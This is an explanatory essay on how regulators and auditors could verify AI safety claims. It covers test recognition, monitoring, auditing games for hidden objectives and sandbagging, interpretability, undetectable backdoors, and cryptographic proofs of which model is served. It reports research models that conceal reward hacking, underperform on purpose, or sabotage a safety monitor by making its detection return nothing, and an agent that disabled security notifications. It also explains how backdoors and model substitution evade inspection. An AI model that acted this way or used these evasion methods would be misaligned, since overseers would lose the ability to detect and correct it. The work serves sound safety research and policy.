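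Seth and Sankarapu are right about a model that recognises every test. Testing a model that recognises 96 percent of them still gives a limit, though a poor one that better tests could improve. Their claim about what governments demand is weaker. They rated 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks by the access to a model each implicitly requires and the access independent testers can get. They acknowledge that the ratings involve judgement, and they checked only four of the frameworks against the original text. Only one of their seven main examples, California's SB 53, received the worst rating, yet an auditor could use company records to check much of what that law requires.

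Seth and Sankarapu consider the objection that aviation and medicine also rely on tests combined with safety cases. They reply that engineers know fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions these products encounter. A general-purpose model has no such limits. Another objection is that a developer can surround a model with controls that would contain it even if it had a hidden objective. They accept that this limits the risk as long as the controls hold, but it does not establish whether the model has such an objective.

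They propose that laws state what tests can and can't prove, and that developers also give testers evidence from inside the model. They would revise their view if, over two or three years, testers routinely used behaviour alone to catch hidden objectives before release.

Legislators can avoid part of the problem by writing requirements about a model's behaviour rather than its internal workings, such as "The agent uses passwords it was not given in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks" instead of "The agent has no hidden objectives". About 300,000 tests without a violation would support the behavioural claim if the tests resembled real tasks.

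### Making tests harder to recognise

An auditor can make tests resemble real tasks by running them without notice. The auditor can open ordinary customer accounts, as with the watermark check, and ask questions like those of other customers. The developer then can't give the auditor's account special treatment, the form of cheating closest to Volkswagen's. This works well for a chatbot, because a tester's question about viruses can be identical to a student's. Testing an agent is harder because the auditor needs a company network with files, colleagues and passwords. The auditor can build a fake network, which the model may recognise, or use a real one, which the model may damage, as the AISI incident shows.

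Developers can also build tests from real use. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue from the same point. For agents, a second language model simulates the software tools' responses, using a snapshot of the project and records of what the tools returned at the time. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the simulated responses can still reveal the test, and that newer models may detect artificial situations that earlier models did not.

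AISI has tried to measure how realistic its tests are. It adapted Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, to imitate a coding agent at work inside an AI company. It then summarised tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code, a programming agent, and ran them through the set-up. Because the tasks were genuine, if a model suspected a test, something in the artificial surroundings must have been responsible. Four leading models from 2025 did little better than chance when asked to tell records of these runs from records of real use. This is encouraging, but those models are now a year old, and a model that can't tell the records apart when asked might still behave differently in tests and in real use.

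Tests drawn from real use also contain few dangerous situations. If one conversation in 100,000 gives the model an opportunity to break the rule, a sample of 10,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. The auditor would then report a perfect score without having tested the rule. Adding such an opportunity to each conversation solves this, but brings back the kind of artificial detail that a model can detect.

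### Monitoring after release

The remaining approach is to count failures in real use, so that the auditor no longer has to assume that tests resemble real use. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists monitoring as one of three parts of oversight, alongside audits before release and investigations after incidents. OpenAI already monitors agents that work for its own staff. One case involved a misunderstanding that a tester would have been unlikely to invent. A user had told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include security notifications and switched them off.

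Monitoring can also detect much rarer failures than testing can. Suppose an agent misuses a password once in ten million uses, and a monitor catches 80 percent of these misuses. At a billion uses a day, the monitor would catch about 80 misuses on the first day. To rule out a misuse rate that high before release, an auditor would need about 30 million clean tests.

Those 80 cases may be hard to find, however, because if the monitor wrongly flags one harmless use in 10,000, someone will have to sort through about 100,000 false alarms from the same day. OpenAI acknowledges that monitors miss some misbehaviour and that findings from its own researchers' work may not apply elsewhere. Safeguards that block an action also make it harder to learn what the model would have done without them. A regulator would find checking harder still, because the developer holds the records. The regulator could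 require the developer to plant known failures in those records and report how many the monitor caught.

Monitoring suits failures that people can repair. If an agent misuses a password, the company can change it the same afternoon and the developer can retrain the agent within weeks. But if a model gives someone usable instructions for growing a pathogen, the monitor may record the failure only after the person has read them. The regulator still needs evidence from before release for harms of that kind.

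## Inspecting the inside of the model

Before release, an inspector can look for evidence in a model's internal calculations as well as in its answers. A model that hides an objective in every test gives the same answers as a model without one, but something inside it must be different. An inspector who could find that difference would not have to think of every dangerous situation in advance. Developers could already show an inspector every number in a model, but working out what the numbers mean is much harder.

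### What each kind of access adds

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of test models, including one trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and to behave normally with everyone else. An inspector checking whether this model gives honest feedback could look for the bias in several ways, depending on what the developer provided.

An inspector with black-box access can only ask questions and read the answers, so they have to guess the trigger and claim to work at Anthropic. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the answers at least come from the system under review.

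An inspector with access to internal activity also sees the numbers that the network's units produce as they process each word. A small program called a probe can learn which patterns in those numbers accompany deception, for example, and flag them even when the answer looks honest. But the bias may leave little trace in the numbers until somebody mentions Anthropic.

An inspector who has the weights can run a private copy with no limit on requests, retrain it, or compare it with the version from before fine-tuning. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that takes the difference between the two sets of weights and keeps only the strongest pattern in it, because the effects of fine-tuning tend to concentrate there.

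Searching the training data and records may be the quickest method. A search for "Anthropic" could find the flattering examples in minutes, if the records are complete and really belong to this model.

An inspector would learn nothing useful by reading the model's weights. Sheshadri and colleagues built their main test models from Llama 3.3 70B, which has about 70 billion weights. Reading them at one per second would take about 2,200 years. Programmers name the parts of ordinary software and add comments, but training produces no names or comments. A single weight can contribute to many behaviours, and its effect depends on the other weights. An inspector therefore has to experiment on the model, for example by changing some of its internal activity and watching how its answers change.

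### What access assessors get

In 2024 developers mostly limited outside auditors to sending a model questions and reading its answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors needed more access. With the weights, they could attack a model more effectively, study its workings and fine-tune it, and they could use the developer's documents to work out where to look for problems.

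By late 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the promise but thinks neither company has fully kept it, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators.

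Mathur also reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal. Each copy of the weights sent to an auditor would weaken that protection. Auditors could instead run their tools inside the cluster and take away only the results. This seems a fair compromise, although they would then depend on the developer's machines and staff.

### Audits with a known answer

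An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model may have missed something. Researchers test auditors with auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the designers wanted, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing its objective found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

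Human teams can play each game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes giving the same model to AI agents that could chat with it, search its training data and use tools that read its internal activity. Using those tools, one agent came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking the model questions.

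An agent working alone solved the game 13 percent of the time, and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Winning depended mainly on searching the training data and reading the model's internal activity. These rates may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic also used this game while developing them.

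A regulator could not conclude much from a clean result at that success rate. If one model in ten had a hidden objective of this kind, and the agents never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower the chance that a particular model had one from 10 percent to about 6 percent.

*AuditBench* broadens the test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and further training not to confess. An investigating agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts, even with ten guesses per attempt. The best extra tool raised this to 58 percent. With this tool, another model writes many different openings, and the model under investigation continues them as plain text instead of as a chat.

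Tools that read internal activity did worse than this. They helped with some models, but not with the hardest group, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and been penalised in training for confessing. On that group, the agent succeeded less often with nine of the twelve tools, including some that don't read internal activity, than with plain chat. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 percent for the easiest group and 22.2 percent for the hardest.

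Tools for reading internal activity did not help to find some behaviours, including the bias towards Anthropic's researchers. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation worked, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which pointed the agent to the bias. The agent then found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

These results suggest that seeing inside a model doesn't automatically improve an audit. But they don't show that ordinary black-box access is enough, because the most successful tools bypass the normal chat format, which customers of commercial models often can't do. The agent was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it often used good tools poorly. When it had the option of making the model continue plain text, it never tried this in two-thirds of attempts. A more capable agent might get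 more from internal activity.

Auditors do best when nobody has tried to hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work but did not teach them to conceal it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of the saboteurs made the monitor's detection functions return nothing.

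A researcher working with an auditing agent identified all five models correctly in two hours. The agent's own reports and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but lost it when summarising and averaging across about 2,100 conversations. The researcher found that evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

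Auditors do much worse when the trainers try hard to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at AISI in which two of five models performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not, but the trainers had given some models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to cause false alarms.

The auditors spent 160 person-hours examining five models, two of which were hiding ability. They could use probes but could not retrain the models. They identified one of the two, missed the other, and wrongly concluded that all three honest models were hiding ability. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

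The retraining was still useful, because a single correct worked example from the test brought out the full ability of both models that had hidden it. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditors could not easily tell which models had been hiding something. A regulator who only wants to know how much a model could help an attacker doesn't need to tell them apart, and could require a little of this training before every test of dangerous abilities. Taylor and colleagues caution that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for reasons of its own.

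### Translating internal activity into words

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain a model completely by breaking it down into understandable parts and describing how they work together, but this has proved difficult. The team now gives more weight to work that can improve safety immediately or within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

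Translating internal activity into text is going better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of internal numbers into an English description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to contain much of the information in the numbers.

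Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method to find cases in which the model internally treated a situation as a test but did not say so. Agents with the method were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. The code is public, along with trained translators for popular open models, so an outside inspector could already use the method on those models.

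The weakness is that the training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the English is accurate. The two copies could in principle settle on wording that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods, and an inspector would have to do the same.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic is starting to base the monitors it runs on its deployed models on translation tools of this kind, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The work has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so an inspector who reads only what the model writes will miss more of how it reached its answer.

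Some researchers are more hopeful about complete explanations. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons, the individual units of a network, even in the largest models. His preliminary estimate is that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz considers this an important result but doesn't think it means interpretability will soon be solved. An inspector could know what every neuron responds to and still not know what the neurons would do together in an untested situation.

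### Hidden behaviour that no inspection can find

Better tools should raise the success rates in these games. But if the trainer is dishonest, there is a mathematical limit to what any tool can find in some models.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only the holder of a secret key can trigger. The company can then sell a service that tells applicants how to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan. The bank tests the model on thousands of ordinary applications and finds nothing wrong.

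"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and hide it from an inspector who can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. The inspector could not, in any practical amount of time, find even one input that the altered model and the original treat differently. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure, an assumption that cryptographers widely accept and online banking relies on.

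For an inspector who also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, each with a single hidden layer. For the first kind, it assumes that no fast method exists for solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the second, it assumes that no fast method exists for finding a faint pattern in noisy data. Newer encryption standards also depend on the difficulty of lattice problems, so a method that exposed backdoors in the first kind of model would probably threaten those standards too.

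Later work has extended the result, but not to the models that most concern regulators. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers some language models, but only if the developer has first scrambled the model's code with a very strong technique similar to encryption. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, call that approach far from practical.

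Their own result covers networks with many layers, and extra computing power would not help the inspector tell an altered model from an unaltered one. However, the result requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, and developers do not build leading language models that way. The backdoor also only makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output.

Nobody has proved that a trainer could hide a backdoor in a model like Claude or ChatGPT from an inspector who has its weights. But a regulator can't assume that this is impossible, and so should not certify that a finished model from an untrusted trainer contains no hidden behaviour.

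These proofs concern a malicious trainer. They don't apply to bad habits that a model picks up by accident, which nobody has designed to escape detection, so they don't show that inspection fails in general. Deliberate backdoors are still a concern, because a single employee or an intruder could plant one without the company's managers knowing.

A regulator could also supervise the training. In the constructions that an inspector cannot detect from the weights, the trainer follows the agreed procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. An inspector could supply those numbers and check that the trainer ran the procedure correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this works when the trainer only provides computing power for a standard method. It is much harder when the trainer also chooses the method, as every leading AI company does.

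The remaining option is to alter the model or its inputs without looking for the backdoor. More training may not remove the backdoor, because a trainer can build some backdoors to survive it. Adding random noise to the inputs can disrupt a trigger, but only if the inspector knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a backdoor can sometimes be removed even when nobody can detect it. Suppose a model should multiply any number by three, but a trainer has made it give a wrong answer for 7. The user picks a random number, say 50, and asks the model about 57 and 50. The model answers 171 and 150, and the difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. The user never enters 7, so the backdoor is not triggered. The method depends on the correct answers following a pattern that the user can exploit, and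 nobody knows of such a pattern that determines whether an answer would help someone make a weapon.

### Which required features an inspector could confirm

An inspector with full access could confirm today that a developer has installed a filter, a monitor or a shutdown control and, if the training records are genuine, that it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. These checks would not show whether the model will refuse. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found neurons in open-weight models that detect harmful text, generally better than a keyword search. An inspector could use such neurons to check whether a model recognises a disguised request. But a model can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it, so the inspector would also need to run behavioural tests.

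A law might instead require developers to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, so that it wouldn't need to refuse requests for it. Inspection can at least expose a false claim that the knowledge has been removed. Shone and Dunlap examined public models whose developers had used "unlearning" methods to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge but leave it in the weights. These models could have passed a test of their answers, and somebody who had the weights might later recover the knowledge. But if an inspector finds nothing in the weights, the knowledge could still be there in a form that the tools don't detect.

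The success rates in the auditing games show that no inspector can yet confirm that a model has no hidden objective. A regulator could still require developers to open their models and records to inspectors, and refuse a licence when an inspector finds a hidden objective. The certificate should state which tools the inspector used and how often those tools had found objectives planted by other researchers.

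## Showing that the approved model is the one running

An assessor approves one file of weights, but the public gets its answers from servers that no outsider can inspect. The developer might switch to a cheaper model when demand is high, or to one that refuses less often, to avoid annoying customers. An engineer might also load the wrong file. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions fairwashing, in which a provider deliberately shows auditors an unbiased model and serves everybody else a biased one.

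The public therefore learns little from an audit until somebody shows that the machines answering users are running the approved file. Cryptographers have several ways to show this, which differ in how much computation they need and in whom the regulator has to trust.

### What the answers give away

Because customers see only text, a provider can save money without their noticing. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways to do this: use a smaller model, store the weights less precisely, drop the early part of a long conversation, or shorten the hidden instructions that precede every question. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several statistical methods for detecting a substitute model and found this difficult. One way for a provider to evade detection is to send only some requests, chosen at random, to the substitute.

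A newer method, TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026), looks for individual answers that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. This helps distinguish partial substitution, which produces a few such answers, from differences in honest providers' settings, which shift all the answers a little. The method detected low rates of substitution with few queries. It would probably do worse against a copy of the approved model fine-tuned to stop refusing one kind of request, because that copy would answer ordinary questions in nearly the same words.

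### A fingerprint of the weights

For more direct evidence, the developer first commits to the approved model by publishing a hash of its weights, while keeping the weights themselves secret. A hash is a short string, typically 256 bits long, computed from a file of any size. Changing a single weight out of 70 billion produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. Anyone who later gets access to a file can compute its hash and compare it with the published one.

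Developers usually build the fingerprint as a tree. They hash each piece of the model, then hash the results in pairs until one string is left. If there are 64 pieces, the developer can prove that one belongs to the approved model by revealing it along with six other hashes. The same tree can also hold the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing words at random. Song includes both in the commitment because they affect the model's answers.

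The idea of committing to a secret rule in advance predates today's chatbots. Kroll and colleagues developed it in the law review article *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), which they had summarised in a blog post, *accountable algorithms* (2016). They wanted computer systems to show "procedural regularity", which means deciding every case by the same rule, fixed beforehand, even if part of it stays secret. A tax office, for example, can't publish how it picks returns to audit, because people would adjust their returns. Instead, it can publish a fingerprint of the rule in January and prove in December that it applied that rule to everyone. The talk abstract *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes how commitments and zero-knowledge proofs together produce decision logs that anyone can check.

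A commitment alone would be enough to catch a developer that gave investigators a different file after an accident, but it wouldn't show which file the servers have loaded.

### Asking the chip

Attestation uses a chip that signs statements about the software a machine is running. The chip's maker gives it a secret signing key at the factory that not even the machine's owner is supposed to be able to read. The maker also publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures.

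Suppose the fingerprint of the approved model's weights begins 9c41, and a regulator wants to know whether a certain server is running that model. When the server started, it fingerprinted its own software, and that software fingerprinted the weights as it loaded them. The regulator sends the server a random number, and the chip signs a message containing that number and both fingerprints. The regulator checks the signature, then compares the fingerprints with those on record. If the developer has loaded another model, the weights' fingerprint won't begin 9c41. If the developer sends a message saved last week, when the approved model was running, the random number will be wrong.

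The fingerprint of the software that runs the model matters as much as the fingerprint of the weights, because the software could be written to fingerprint the approved weights file and then run a different one. Somebody therefore has to read the software's code before the regulator accepts its fingerprint.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) builds a whole audit this way. The developer loads encrypted weights into an enclave, a sealed part of a machine whose memory the operator can't read, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions, so neither sees the other's secrets. The chip signs a statement that ties the fingerprints of the model and the test to the score, and this is published in a public log. Later, customers receive a signature that covers the model, their question, the answer and the score. Signing every answer also fixes a weakness in the regulator's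 exchange, where a developer could keep one server running the approved model for inspections and send customers to another.

The prototype was slow, running a compressed Llama model with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors at less than two tokens a second. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips that support attestation to cut the overhead to perhaps five times. Developers also have their own reason to adopt the technology, because it can protect their weights from theft. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announced research with that aim. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a server in Anthropic's design releases decryption keys only to machines whose measurements match, though Anthropic called the design just a sketch.

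Attackers with physical access to a machine have broken the attestation of commercial chips. The makers say they never promised to stop such attacks. noze reports that Nvidia's white paper on its H100 chip lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as out of scope. That limit is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company, but a regulator has to worry about a cheat who owns the building that houses the machines. Inspectors could seal the machines and visit them unannounced. They could also require attestation from two makers' chips, so that a cheat would have to break both, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that breaking either one would then be enough to leak the weights or the test questions.

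### Proving an answer

With a zero-knowledge proof, the regulator doesn't have to trust a chip maker. The developer attaches to an answer a proof of this statement:

*I hold weights W with fingerprint h, and W gives output y on input x.*

The customer knows h, x and y, but learns nothing about the values in W. The proof covers one completed calculation, unlike a formal proof of how a model behaves on every input.

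Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), multiplied by the table with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), gives the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks a random pair of numbers, say (1, 10). Multiplying the second table by this pair gives (65, 87), and multiplying the first table by that result gives (239, 543). Multiplying the claimed product by the original pair also gives (239, 543), so the claim passes. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 553, and the claim would have failed.

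This saves nothing on such small tables, but for two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it replaces a billion multiplications with three million. Proof systems combine similar tricks with commitments. The developer commits to the numbers in its calculation, and a hash of that commitment then determines the random numbers, so the developer can't choose convenient ones. Further cryptography hides the numbers in the calculation.

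*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to check that the model a customer is using is the one that was tested. The developer publishes the model's test results with a proof that contains a fingerprint of its weights. A customer who doubts a later answer can demand a proof for that answer and check that the fingerprint is the same. The largest language model tried in the paper had only 250,000 weights.

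A year later, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) described converting DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, into a form suitable for proofs, but gave times for only some of the model's components. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which produces proofs for answers from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented a system for longer texts.

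| Source | Model | What the proof covered | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 weights | One token | 46 minutes |
| Wang, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion weights | One table multiplication, for 24 tokens | 57 hours |
| Help Net Security on FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion active per token | A request of 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average |
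| Solberg, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion weights | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |

Hardware accounts for part of the improvement, since Wang's proofs ran on a desktop processor and the two newest systems use powerful graphics chips. Software also made a large difference. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model.

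Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, because each one reveals a little about the calculation. About 19,000 of them would expose a secret model's weights, so the system suits open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights.

Proving still takes a lot of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found published proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much graphics-chip time as ordinary software needs to process the same text. At its reported speed, a service that proved a billion requests of 1,024 tokens a day would need about 108,000 H100 chips. Each commitment covers only about 16 million requests, so the developer would have to renew it every 23 minutes, but preparing a new one takes 39 minutes. If the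 service proved only one request in a thousand, 108 chips would be enough, and a commitment would last 16 days. A customer can check a proof in 17 seconds without a graphics chip, but would have to download about 19 megabytes for each request.

The larger difficulty is that FlashProve and Sable prove what a version of the model that uses only whole numbers computes, not what today's servers compute. They use this version because ordinary servers round their results in ways that vary with the software and the workload. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that Anthropic scored 192 stored replies from a conventional server, and none matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. A developer would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to the public, and the assessor would have to test that version. The loss of quality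 may be tolerable. Solberg's conversions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a broad exam, though the older Qwen2.5 model became noticeably worse at predicting text.

Song proposes leaving the servers as they are and checking that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation are right to within rounding error. But at the default settings, a provider could do just under half of the computation wrongly on every answer and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth requires 2,073 checks per answer, compared with 315 at the default. The prototype also took 450 seconds to prove an answer from a model with 0.6 billion weights, which is far smaller than leading models.

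### Re-running a sample

A regulator can deter cheating without requiring a proof of every answer. South and colleagues suggest "predict, then prove", in which the developer answers immediately, keeps a record, and produces the proof later if someone asks for it. A checker who has the weights can avoid the cryptography by rerunning the approved model on a random sample of logged requests.

Suppose a developer sends 1 percent of a million requests to an unapproved model, and the checker re-runs 0.1 percent of the million, or 1,000 requests. Each re-run has a 99 percent chance of missing the substitution. The chance that all 1,000 miss it is 0.99^1000, or about e⁻¹⁰, so the chance of at least one catch is

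1 − e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 99.995%

The method is much weaker against rare substitutions. If the developer diverts only one request in 10,000, perhaps to give a single customer a less restricted model, the same 1,000 re-runs have less than a 10 percent chance of catching it. The checker would need about 30,000 re-runs for a 95 percent chance.

These figures depend on the logs being accurate. A developer could send customers answers from the unapproved model but log answers from the approved one. To prevent this, the regulator could make the developer publish a fingerprint of each day's log before anyone draws the sample, and let customers confirm that the log contains the answers they received. Even incomplete logs would improve on some current practice. Amazon's Bedrock, a service that hosts models for other companies, leaves logging off by default, according to noze.

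The figures also assume that the approved model gives the same output when the checker runs it again. Computers round as they calculate, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling together. If this changes one word, everything that follows changes too, as Solberg notes. But the differences aren't random, and researchers have predicted the exact results of several Nvidia chips by emulating them on ordinary processors. The checker would need to know the type of chip, the software version and the other conditions that affect rounding, as well as the full conversation and the random numbers used to pick words.

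Anchuri and colleagues check each answer with a method that takes the developer milliseconds instead of minutes. The developer commits to all the values that the network's units produced while generating the answer. The checker starts at a random unit in the output, checks its value against the units that feed into it, moves to one of those at random, and continues back to the input. The method can reveal a substitute that behaves very differently from the approved model, but it gives a much weaker guarantee of catching a near-copy with one refusal removed. It also exposes some of the weights.

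### Proofs about training

An assessor may also want to know how the developer made the approved file, for example whether it used the safety examples in its training records. Before training starts, the developer would publish fingerprints of the code, the data in the order the model will see it, and the random numbers that set the initial weights. During training, it would save the weights at regular intervals, say 10,000 times, and publish a fingerprint of each saved copy. The assessor would pick some intervals at random, load the copy from the start of each, repeat the training up to the next copy, and compare the fingerprint of the result with the published one.

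Repeating 100 of the 10,000 intervals costs 1 percent as much as the original training, or $3 million for a run that cost $300 million. If the developer departed from its records in 3 percent of the intervals, the checker has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If it departed in only one interval, the chance is 1 percent, and one interval may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour. The checker should therefore always repeat the last stage, in which the developer trains the model to refuse, because it is short and has the most influence on the behaviour the law is likely to regulate.

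The same rounding differences make exact comparison difficult. If the checker allows for small mismatches, a small deliberate change could hide among them.

A zero-knowledge proof of training would let the checker confirm how a model was trained without seeing the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such a proof would take for models with up to 13 billion weights by timing individual operations on artificial numbers and adding up the results, rather than by proving a complete training run. Anchuri and colleagues note that proofs of training can be slower than proofs of answers, because training happens rarely. But training also takes vastly more computation than a single answer.

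Even a flawless record shows only that the developer trained the model on the data it listed. Somebody still has to read the data, and the record doesn't cover training that the developer never registered.

### What the law asks for

The laws and bills of 2024 to 2026 mostly rely on developers' own accounts of which model is running. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers describe each version on the market. The federal off-switch bill, H.R. 9917, would let officials use telemetry or an inspection to verify that a company had obeyed a shutdown order, but those checks would not show which model the company serves at other times. Neither measure appears to require commitments, attestation or cryptographic proofs, and California's SB 53 and SB 813 and Illinois's SB 315 don't appear to either.

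Infobae reports that Anthropic thinks FlashProve could help regulators who allow companies to serve only approved models. Anthropic has not announced plans to use it in its own commercial services, according to Ticong, and describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact.

Commitments would be the easiest of these tools to require. A fingerprint takes little computation to produce and doesn't reveal the weights, so California could ask its independent verification organisations to record one for every model they test. Attestation is a reasonable next step for developers that already use suitable chips. Requiring a proof of every answer would be too early, but a regulator could pay for a pilot in which a developer provides proofs for a few thousand answers chosen at random.

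### Filters and off switches

These tools let a regulator apply the results of an audit to the answers that people receive, but they don't show that a model is safe or make up for a weak audit. If the approved model explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen, a valid proof will only confirm that the approved model gave the explanation.

Approval may also depend on software outside the model. If a developer turns off a filter that stops nine in ten dangerous answers, ten times as many reach the public, but the model's fingerprint stays the same. The regulator therefore also needs fingerprints of the filter and of the software that sends every answer through it. Attestation can cover both, because a chip can sign a statement about all the software on a machine. Covering the filter with a proof is harder, because many filters are themselves AI models. Song leaves separate filter models out of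 the first version of *FlashProve-Next* and suggests giving them their own commitments.

Attestation can also show that nobody has altered the shutdown program on a particular server, but it doesn't replace a shutdown drill.

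## Changes after approval, copies, and developers who never apply

Proof that a company is running the approved model is useful only until the company replaces that model, and leading developers release new versions every few months. The proof also doesn't cover a copy that somebody has altered on their own machine, or a model whose developer never sought approval. In all of these cases, the public may encounter a model without the required safety feature, even though an inspector once found that feature in another model.

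### When an update needs a new approval

Developers can weaken a safeguard without meaning to. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, a kind of extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, in this case biology that could help with weapons. When they trained the protected model further on ordinary, unrelated Wikipedia text, the safeguard quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tuned a model on its own sales records might do similar damage without noticing.

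If a regulator required a new approval after every change, developers would put off useful repairs. The EU's AI Act instead requires a new approval for a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. This includes any change that may affect whether the system complies with the Act, and the Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system as an example.

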